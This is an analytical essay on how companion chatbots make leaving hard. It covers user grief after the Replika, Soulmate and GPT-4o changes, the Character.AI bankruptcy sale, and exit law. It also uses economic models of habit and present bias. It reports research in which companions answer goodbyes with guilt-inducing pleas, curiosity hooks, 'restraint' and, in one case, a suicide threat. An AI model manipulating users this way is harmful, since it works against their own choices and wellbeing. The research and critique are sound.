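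No study has quantified the grief users feel when they choose to leave a chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from cases where the company ended or changed the relationship.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning, and companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Replika's Reddit groups from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to about 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a one-point fall over the same weeks of 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let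 users who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

Some of that anger was surely the ordinary anger of customers who had paid for a feature and lost it. De Freitas and colleagues compared the episode with a later Replika update that produced no such reaction, but that update added something rather than taking something away.

Their surveys better separate grief from annoyance. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things and rate their reactions out of 100. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app or car. But they expected to mourn Replika more (64, against 47 for a favourite brand), and only a pet scored higher, at 75. The researchers recruited through Replika's official channels with help from its chief executive, so the respondents were probably among its more devoted users.

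Unlike Replika, the Soulmate app shut down completely in 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks gathered written accounts from 58 of its users around the time of the closure. Many described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to rebuild the companion on another platform, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Some also reported anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Lai adds that users in Banks's study tried to "reincarnate" a companion when they thought its persona could move, and grieved for it as irrecoverable when they thought it belonged to the app. So the harm of leaving depends partly on what users believe they are losing.

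Lai read 1,482 English posts about GPT-4o that carried the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported crying all morning. The posts Lai read came from only 381 accounts, though, and their writers were trying to change OpenAI's mind, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. OpenAI soon restored the model, but only temporarily. Developers lost access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers a much larger set of posts, found that people also argued about the length of notice, the pace of retirement and whether old versions should stay available.

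Do and colleagues studied 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In the platforms' Reddit groups, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose as soon as a disruption began. Several reactions were worse when the change affected the relationship more and when the company did less to help users through it. The size of the average effect should be interpreted with some caution because, apart from shutdowns and other complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only events that had already drawn a documented backlash.

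This grief does not by itself show that users were trapped. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their Replika, and people don't treat grief for a pet as a sign that the owner needed protection from it. People grieve for what they value, so the protests are partly evidence for the third premise. Nguyen and colleagues similarly treat attachment as harmless in itself. In 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, they found signs of emotional overreliance in 63% and observable harm in about 10%.

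Grief becomes a barrier to exit when a person wants to leave but stays to avoid grieving. The studies of disruptions mostly covered people who wanted to keep the companion they had, so they probably overstate how much someone who chose to leave would suffer. Someone who chooses to leave can pick the moment and prepare for it, and Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which advance warning softened the loss. Still, a user can want to be rid of a companion they once valued highly and remain attached to it.

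### The sale of Character.AI

Millions of Character.AI users now face a version of this choice. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared. It reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

In November a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed terms of sale, which covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. The chats include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some of them with characters posing as therapists.

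On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts and data do not transfer. The buyer has committed to maintaining Character.AI's privacy standards. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

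For adults the sale is much better than a shutdown, since nobody has to lose a companion. But the new owner, Smirks and Pangs, did not exist until 13 November, and the sale contract named no parent company or investors. Users who distrust it can delete their accounts and lose the characters, or stay and let a company they don't know hold their chats. Many will stay, and the company will have little way of telling who trusts it and who couldn't face deleting a friend. Users who leave also can't take back what they have already told a character, which may be what worries some of them most.

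## Chatbot design that discourages leaving

The grief and loss of shared history that a user would face on leaving a chatbot grow over months of use. A chatbot can also make leaving harder within seconds, by objecting when the user says goodbye. If she stays because of the objection, her staying counts as a choice under the exit argument.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a standard account of persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Persuasion offers reasons that a person can weigh. Coercion leaves the person no acceptable alternative. Manipulation exploits weaknesses in the person's judgement and, on their account, does so covertly.

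Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot at eleven at night that she is going to bed. If it replies, "You wanted to send that cover letter tonight, and it's due at midnight," that is persuasion, provided it is true. If it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", a line researchers took from a real app, that is manipulation. "Log off now and I'll delete the novel we've been writing" would be coercion if the chatbot could delete the novel and the user couldn't bear to lose it.

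The manipulative reply is hardly covert, which is a problem for Susser and his co-authors. They could answer that the company's financial interest in keeping the user there is still hidden. The philosopher Robert Noggle's account seems to fit better. For Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for instance by making a person who has done nothing wrong feel guilty. A user who goes to bed wrongs nobody, at least if nothing in the system can suffer, so guilt would be inappropriate.

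A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices that they would not otherwise make and that serve the provider. An old example is confirmshaming, where the button for declining a discount reads "No, I like paying full price". Some dark patterns, such as a cancel link in tiny grey type, aren't manipulative in Noggle's sense because they work by being hard to find. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded 276 dark patterns in five companion apps, using a definition that applies "regardless of designer intent". Their annotators disagreed about 23 of these, often over when ordinary marketing becomes harmful.

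### Why the moment of leaving matters

A user who types "I'm going to head off now" has said she wants to leave. If she is still chatting ten minutes later, either she found a reason to change her mind or something else kept her there.

Without any pressure, a user stays when *s*, the value of staying, is at least *a* − *k*, the value of the best alternative minus the exit cost. A plea adds a momentary pull, *m*, without making the conversation any better. She now stays when

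*s* + *m* ≥ *a* − *k*.

Suppose a user values sleep at 10 and another half-hour of chat at 6, and the unpleasantness of breaking off takes 1 away from the value of leaving. She leaves, because 9 is more than 6. Now suppose the chatbot pleads with her to stay, which adds 4 to the pull of chatting but doesn't make the chat more valuable to her. She stays, because 10 is more than 9, and ends up 3 worse off, but the company sees only that she stayed.

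The reminder about the cover letter is different because it raises her estimate of *s*, the value of staying up. If the reminder is accurate, her staying is decent evidence that she is better off. Unlike manipulation, persuasion at the moment of leaving therefore doesn't undermine the inference that a user who stays has chosen to.

A farewell is good evidence that someone wants to leave, but it isn't proof. People sometimes tell their friends they should be going and then talk for another hour.

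### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The main evidence comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether users say goodbye to chatbots or just close the app, by searching real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot (an early chatbot), 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish (a companion app for wellbeing) and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and among the longest the rate could exceed half. So the most engaged users are the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the chatbot a chance to respond.

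De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and classified the 1,200 replies. On the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies contained at least one of six tactics:

- Premature exit (34% of the 374): the reply suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
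- Emotional neglect (21%): the reply implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- Pressure to respond (20%): the reply demands an answer, for instance about where the user is going.
- Fear of missing out (16%): the reply dangles something worth staying for, such as a selfie.
- Restraint (13%): the character grabs the user's arm, or says that the user may not go.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%): the conversation carries on as if the user had not said it.

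A few replies used more than one tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish.

Counting every premature-exit reply as manipulation seems a little harsh, since a decent friend might also say "You're leaving already?" Even without that category, about a quarter of the replies on the five apps used another tactic. The tactic called restraint isn't coercion in Susser and his co-authors' sense, because the character holds the user back only in the text and the close button still works.

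A bigger problem is that on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users write many of those characters. A character may discourage people from leaving because the user who created it wrote it to be possessive. This could explain part of the high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie. It can't explain Replika's 31%, since Replika offers a single companion made by the company.

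The result for Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and it sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. The audit therefore can't separate the effects of its mission and its finances. General models can also let users leave. In a dialogue included in *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite consistently respects a user's wish to go.

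### What the replies do to users

To test whether these replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie gave either a neutral goodbye or a reply using one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation by clicking a prominent button, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

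After a neutral goodbye, participants sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After the curiosity hook, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also prolonged the chat, but by less. The weakest was the plea "I exist solely for you", after which participants sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

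De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, to see which feelings accounted for the extra conversation. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with short, angry replies. Guilt explained none of the extra conversation, perhaps because participants had met the chatbot only fifteen minutes earlier. Expected enjoyment explained none of it either. This finding is the most damaging to the exit argument, because it suggests that people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more.

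Much of what the experiment counts as engagement was people trying to leave a second time. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied at least once after a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". People did leave, usually within a minute or two, so the tactics delayed them and took some effort to resist but mostly didn't change their decision.

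The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative replies asked a question or left something unsaid. A friendly question such as "Doing anything nice tomorrow?" might have produced extra messages too, but no group in the experiment received one. Some of the effect could therefore come from users replying out of ordinary politeness.

In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Expected enjoyment was about 57 out of 100 with or without the hook, while curiosity rose from about 51 to 68. The hook evidently doesn't need a relationship to work, but we can't infer much from fifteen-minute conversations about a woman who has talked to the same companion every night since her divorce, and guilt might affect her strongly.

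All these participants were paid, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on people who use their own companion at home and want to end the chat for their own reasons. The measured effect is also small, at most 82 extra seconds on average. Repeated every night, that would add up to about eight hours a year, although regular users might well learn to ignore the chatbot's attempts to keep them talking.

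### Leaving a persona or an account

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. They asked participants to share excerpts from their chats, and 13 did. Several participants described what happened when they tried to end the relationship.

A 21-year-old woman had been dating a Character.AI chatbot that another user had based on a mentally ill character from a book she didn't know. It seemed gentlemanly at first, but later called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't real, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but her companion's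 goodbye made her wonder whether to keep the app. When she logged back in several years later for the study, it told her it had missed her.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns. These are interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interest and against their own. The concept goes beyond farewells. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, describe seven kinds, and at least three of them could make leaving harder:

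- Endless coaxing: the chatbot follows each answer with another question. A user who mentioned a nine o'clock curfew got the reply that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.
- Soliciting care: the chatbot asks for comfort. One user said that she sometimes regenerated such messages to get rid of them, and then felt bad for having ignored what her companion said.
- Baiting: the chatbot starts a quarrel, and people don't like to walk out in the middle of one. A user in Chen and Hiniker's study said that arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay to make up.

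A study of sixteen people can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited on social media and approached some participants because they had already posted about their AI relationships, and the participants picked the excerpts. Chen and Hiniker also repeatedly say that companions "are designed" to hold on to users, which goes further than their evidence because chat logs don't show why a chatbot wrote what it did.

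Rauh and colleagues told each of the five companions they tested that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most either expressed sadness or asked the user to explain. Linky's character asked, "Why would you do that?" Nomi's wrote, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". These were single messages, but the companions sent them to new accounts with which they had little history.

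*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a well-known pop-up that Character.AI itself showed to users who asked to delete their accounts. It warned that they would lose their characters, chats, likes and posts, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together", and that the deletion was irreversible. Much of this is useful persuasion, because users ought to know that deletion is permanent, but "the love that we shared" adds no information. The paper paraphrases a Reddit user who found the "we" manipulative and thought it was meant to make children reconsider at the last moment.

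### Whether competition punishes manipulation

A defender of the exit argument can reply that chatbots that give manipulative replies to goodbyes will lose customers and have to change. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for this. In their last study, 1,137 adults read a short exchange in which a user of a fictional app says goodbye, then rated how likely they would be to quit the app on a 100-point scale. The table compares their answers with results from the earlier experiment, in which other people received the same manipulative replies.

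| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70 |

Begging and grabbing do seem bad for business. They raised people's intention to quit by 24 to 28 points, and made them more willing to warn others and more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. Some participants in the earlier experiment complained on Reddit, unprompted, that Jessie was "clingy" and "possessive".

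The curiosity hook produced by far the most extra conversation. People who read it rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to want to quit. Telling users that they were leaving too soon also did little to make them want to quit. A company that tested how its farewells affected cancellations would drop the begging and keep the hook. So competition may well get rid of the manipulation that users resent, but it would leave in place the kind that most prolongs conversations.

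The audit suggests that most companies hadn't done even that much testing. Emotional neglect was more common than the curiosity hook, although it annoyed people more and kept them chatting for less time. This may mean that the companies weren't deliberately optimizing how their chatbots responded to goodbyes. It also suggests that, even on some of the most downloaded apps, competition hadn't yet removed the tactics it is best able to remove.

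Competition does even less to discourage a message like Character.AI's pop-up. Only people who are already deleting their accounts see it, so the company loses little extra business by annoying them and benefits whenever one of them hesitates. The main risk to the company is bad publicity.

Also, people who say they would quit an imaginary app may not quit a real one. Someone attached to a companion has more to lose than a survey participant reading about a stranger's chat, so the study probably makes the market reply look stronger than it would be in practice.

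### When nobody wrote the plea

De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the chatbots produce these farewells, and some possible explanations reflect much worse on the company than others. A designer may have written an instruction to keep users talking. Or the company may have trained its model to favour replies that lead to longer sessions, in which case lines like "one more thing" could become common without anyone at the company having written or even read them. The model may just be imitating the fiction in its training data, where lovers' partings are usually dramatic. Or a user may have written a jealous character and published it for others to use.

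Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation is intentional, and so does Noggle, at least in his original account. On that view, a chatbot's plea to stay isn't manipulation if no person intended it. It would be odd for the law to depend on this, since a user who stays up because of the plea is just as tired in the morning either way. Intent also makes no difference to the exit argument's inference that users who stay have chosen to, because her staying is just as poor a guide to what she wanted when nobody intended the plea.

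A company that wrote the plea is more to blame than one that overlooked it. But people can be responsible for harm they didn't intend, as a carmaker is when it fails to test its brakes, and it is easy to test how a chatbot responds to goodbyes. The audit needed only 200 conversations per app, each a few messages long. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that short product-design cycles can leave designers unaware of what happens late in a user's relationship with a companion. That may be a fair excuse for harms that take years to appear, but not for a reply that appears after four messages. Once researchers have published the rates for named apps, a company that changes nothing has in effect decided to keep the behaviour.

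User-made characters are the hardest case. A man who writes himself a jealous girlfriend and enjoys her jealousy has chosen to have her plead with him to stay, whereas the woman whose chatbot boyfriend threatened suicide hadn't written the character or known what it was based on. A platform could treat the two cases differently, for example by turning off such behaviour unless a user asks for it. It could also forbid the behaviour when a user is trying to end the relationship, which is when it does the most harm.

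### What easy-cancellation law covers

American law already has many rules on companies that make it hard to leave, but almost all of them concern subscriptions. The main federal statute is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires an online seller whose charges continue until the customer objects to disclose the terms before taking payment details, get express consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

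The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, tried to go further in October 2024 with a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. In July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The court didn't object to the idea itself. The FTC started again in March 2026, but it has published no draft text and has asked whether a new rule is even necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the agency has meanwhile kept bringing cases under the 2010 act and its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. Some places have their own rules, including New York City, which requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel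 rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

Breaking the existing law can be expensive. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime membership without proper consent and made cancelling needlessly difficult. According to the FTC, Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The settlement requires Amazon to offer an easy way to cancel.

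Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five companion apps they studied were unclear about how to unsubscribe. A simple cancellation page would fix that, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from pleading with users to stay. Someone who says goodnight isn't cancelling a subscription, and most users pay nothing, so there is no recurring charge for the law to stop. Even when a subscriber does want to cancel, comparing cancellation with signing up is mostly a matter of counting steps and clicks, and a plea can talk her out of cancelling without adding any.

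The FTC's 2023 draft rule came closer. It would have required sellers to ask cancelling customers whether they wanted to hear any offers or reasons to stay, and to stop if they said no. The agency dropped this requirement from the final rule. It would have covered a message on the cancellation page, and perhaps a companion chatbot that customers had to talk to in order to cancel, but not a conversation at bedtime.

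Deception law might cover some chatbot pleas to stay. Chen and Hiniker point to Match Group, a dating company that sent people notices of romantic interest to get them to subscribe. The FTC sued over what it called fake love interest advertisements, and Match is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A companion that writes "I would miss you deeply" also claims feelings it probably doesn't have. But Match's customers thought a real person might be interested in them, while a companion's user usually knows she is talking to software. A company that has clearly told users this can argue that it didn't deceive them.

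Lighter rules therefore mostly don't regulate how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. A requirement that it accept a clear goodbye would be a design limit, and some of the new companion-chatbot statutes now include some kind of design limit. The requirement would be narrow because it would apply only after a user had said she was leaving. Until then, the companion could be as warm as she liked.

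## Habit and self-control

Suppose a companion chatbot never pleads with users to stay and answers every goodbye with "Sleep well." A user who decided in the morning to log off by 11 p.m. may still be talking to it at 1 a.m. Nobody has manipulated her, and the close button works. A defender of the exit argument could say that she stayed because she wanted to, despite her earlier decision. Answering this defense requires explaining how a person can freely do something and still not want to do it.

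### Four reasons for coming back

Someone who opens a chatbot every night could be doing so for at least four reasons, and a company's usage figures would look the same for all of them:

- Habit: getting into bed prompts her to open the app with little thought. She could break a mere habit without much distress, for instance by charging her phone in the kitchen.
- Strong preference: she has thought about it, and likes these conversations more than anything else she could do at that hour.
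- Dependence: she relies on the chatbot for comfort, so going without it distresses her, or it has displaced the people she used to turn to.
- Addiction: she has lost control over her use and carries on despite serious harm to the rest of her life.

Strong preference, habit and dependence can overlap, and a habit can grow into dependence. Only a strong preference clearly supports the exit argument's third premise, that staying is good evidence that the product serves the user. Dependence is compatible with that premise, since people are usually glad to depend on their spouses.

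In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to tell the cases apart, based on the desires people have about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict doesn't want to act on his craving, but he does. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. Both take the drug, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which is which.

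Both attitudes appear among teenage users of Character.AI. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) studied 318 posts by users who presented themselves as 13 to 17 years old. One felt unable to stop "no matter how much I want to quit". Another asked, "if it brings me joy, is it actually a bad thing?" Some users of companion chatbots also seem content to be dependent. A study by Liu and colleagues, described in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use.

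But a wish to stop isn't always a person's own considered judgement. Some of the teenagers hid their chatbot use because they expected people to judge them. A user who wishes she didn't enjoy her companion may only be embarrassed, and might happily continue if nobody mocked her.

### Rational addiction

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even an addict can be carrying out a sensible plan. In their model, past use builds up a stock, *S*, which fades over time. If *c* is how much a person uses in one period and *d* is the share of the stock that fades, then

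next period's *S* = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *c*.

In a harmful addiction, more past use leaves a person worse off overall but makes further use more attractive. A woman who has talked to a chatbot every night for a year may have let her friendships lapse, which leaves her worse off and makes tonight's chat matter more to her. Becker and Murphy assumed that people foresee these effects and choose the pattern of use that gives them the best life overall, giving later years somewhat less weight.

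On this view, a person can be addicted, unhappy and rational. After a divorce, she might value chatting so much that she starts knowing how hard it will be to stop. If she later says she wants to quit but doesn't, she wishes she were someone who had never started, but quitting now would leave her worse off than continuing. The theory can also explain why some people quit abruptly, because a small cut in use may not last when the addiction is strong.

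The rational addiction model supports nearly all of the exit argument. Gruber and Kőszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, explain that under this model the government's only role is to correct for the harm that users do to other people. That would include neglect of a user's child but not the user's own lost sleep. Because the model assumes that users know what they are getting into, it fits well with disclosure and a ban on deception, which are part of lighter rules.

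The model's assumption of foresight has some evidence behind it. Gruber and Köszegi found in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001) that American smokers respond to cigarette tax increases that states have enacted but not yet put into effect. But they also point to strong evidence that smokers underestimate how hard it will be to quit and look for ways to control themselves. Someone who smokes according to a lifelong plan would not need such help. In *Smoking’s ‘Internalities’*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, Gruber concluded that the rational model has "little evidence to recommend it".

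### Present bias

The main alternative is that people give extra weight to whatever is happening now. The economist David Laibson made the standard formula popular in the 1990s, in work on why people save too little. If *u* is how good or bad each period is, a person at time 0 values the future as

*u*₀ + *β* × (*δ* *u*₁ + *δ*² *u*₂ + …).

Here *δ* represents ordinary patience, which makes each further day count slightly less than the one before, while *β* reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion. If *β* is 1, the person has no present bias and sticks to her plans unless she learns something new, but if it is below 1, she may change them just because the time to act has arrived.

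Suppose a late chat is worth 6 to a user tonight and costs her 9 tomorrow in tiredness and missed work. Let *β* be 0.5 and *δ* be 1, so that all later effects count half. At eleven at night, the chat is worth

6 − 0.5 × 9 = 1.5,

and she chats. But when she thinks about tomorrow night's chat a day ahead, both its pleasure and its cost lie in the future, so it is worth

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 9 = −1.5,

and she resolves to stop. The next night she chats again. Nothing about the chat has changed, she has learned nothing new, and the exit was open the whole time. Counting all days equally, she loses 3 every night. With these values, anyone whose *β* is below two thirds will make the same mistake.

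She might then decide to delete the app. Suppose deleting it takes no effort and would end the habit for good. If she deletes it tonight, she gives up a chat that seems worth 1.5 now. If she waits until tomorrow, she gets tonight's chat and everything after that is the same. So she prefers to wait, and the next day she prefers to wait again. After a month of this she has lost 90, even though she could have deleted the app on any day without effort.

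Much depends on whether she expects to keep postponing. If she does, she will realise that the alternative to deleting the app tonight is never deleting it. She would then lose 3 a night over the following 29 nights, which comes to 43.5 even at half weight, so giving up 1.5 tonight is well worth it. Economists call such a person sophisticated, and someone who believes she will delete it tomorrow naive. The smokers who underestimate how hard it is to quit seem to be at least partly naive.

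Deleting an app rarely ends its use for good, because reinstalling it takes a minute. If the bother of reinstalling counts for less than 1.5 to her, she will be back the next night. Shen and colleagues paraphrase one Reddit user as writing, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

### What present bias implies for regulation

If users are present-biased, some of the harm falls on their own later selves, and economists call such costs internalities. Gruber and Köszegi argued that governments should take these costs into account, and estimated that the best cigarette tax would then be at least a dollar a pack higher. A tax on late-night chatting sounds a little absurd, but the example can show how other rules would affect the same user:

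- A working delete button makes no difference, since she could already leave.
- A warning that late chats make people tired also makes no difference, because she has already counted the 9. It would help someone who thought the cost was only 4, but only if her *β* is above two thirds, so that the true cost outweighs the chat even after she discounts it.
- A time limit that she can dismiss with one tap doesn't stop her, because dismissing it costs less than the 1.5 she expects to gain.
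- A lock that she sets the day before and can't undo at night does stop her. She would choose to set it, because at that point she wants to prevent the chat. Gamblers already have something similar in self-exclusion.
- A design limit could make the late chat less gripping, for example by stopping the chatbot from starting new storylines after midnight. If that cuts tonight's value from 6 to 4, the chat is worth 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and she goes to bed.

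The design limit also affects people who don't need it. A night-shift worker who can sleep until noon loses nothing from a late chat, but would lose 2 a night under the limit. The limit saves the first user 3, so by simple addition it does more good than harm if more than 40% of late-night users are like her. The lock would save her just as much and he would lose nothing, so it is the better rule if people like her use it. A naive user may not use it, because she thinks she will go to bed on time anyway.

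Lighter rules do little for a present-biased user who already knows the downsides of using a chatbot. Even with honest information and the option to leave, she keeps using it as she did before.

A defender of the exit argument could ask why the user's judgement at breakfast should overrule her judgement at eleven the night before. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, treats this as a conflict between a person's selves at different times and applies a test from welfare economics, under which a rule passes if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose. Here they could, since tomorrow's self would gain 9 and tonight's would lose 6. But Rasmusen finds that, for someone who can't borrow freely, this test can justify banning a vice even if the person has no present bias. The test therefore seems too permissive, because it would let the state overrule people who are consistently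 impatient and regret nothing.

A better answer is that the user herself disagrees with the choice she makes at eleven whenever she thinks about it at any other time. This doesn't refute the first premise, that adults may run their own lives, and someone who cares most about liberty could say that adults are entitled to be weak-willed. But it is hard to object to the lock on those grounds, because the user chooses it.

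Economists have measured self-control problems on social media, but no one seems to have done the same for companion chatbots. The closest evidence comes from trials that followed people for several weeks.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Present bias can explain the late chat only if the user enjoys it. Psychologists who study addiction describe another possibility, in which people keep wanting something while enjoying it less. They distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when a gambler keeps playing long after it has stopped being fun.

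Kirk and colleagues looked for this split in their four-week trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a warmer or colder version of the same chatbot. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and at the end of each week they rated statements about attachment. The measure of wanting, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

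In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. A company that judges its chatbot by users' first reactions will therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy its warmth a month later.

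Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and slightly faster with the warm versions. It was also 6 points higher on average with those versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Attachment also rises as novelty fades in good marriages, so the rise isn't worrying in itself. But Kirk and colleagues note that people in a deepening relationship should also feel better understood, and here that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week.

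At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. The pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 against 36). Some of this was surely politeness. In a parallel study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 other people had a single session, and the odds of a goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. Repeated contact therefore seems to make people more likely to say goodbye than politeness alone would, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other. On average, similar numbers of people said goodbye to warm and cold versions, because many also said goodbye to the coldest one.

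After four weeks, the warm versions had produced no detectable benefit to emotional or social health, on scales covering depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. They improved people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold versions did, but this advantage faded. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. Judging by the single-session group, this was because those who discussed policy had improved, while those who discussed their feelings had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better.

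The warm versions also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. This counts against the third premise, because demand for companionship grew without any measurable gain in wellbeing. But enjoyment has some value, and 93% of participants said they enjoyed the study.

### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide large differences between individuals, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

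| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues call the combination of rising wanting and falling liking a signal of dependency formation. It was more common with the warm versions, with one additional person showing it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to policy discussions with a cold one, the figure was one in 11. Emotional conversation with a warm version is the closest to how people use companion apps.

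This pattern is a statistical signal, not a diagnosis. The classification depends on the direction of two trend lines, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly is grouped with someone in real trouble. The odds ratios also imply that about 18% of the people who discussed public policy with a cold, formal chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 27% of those who had emotional conversations with a warm one. It would be strange to call that 18% dependent on their chatbot.

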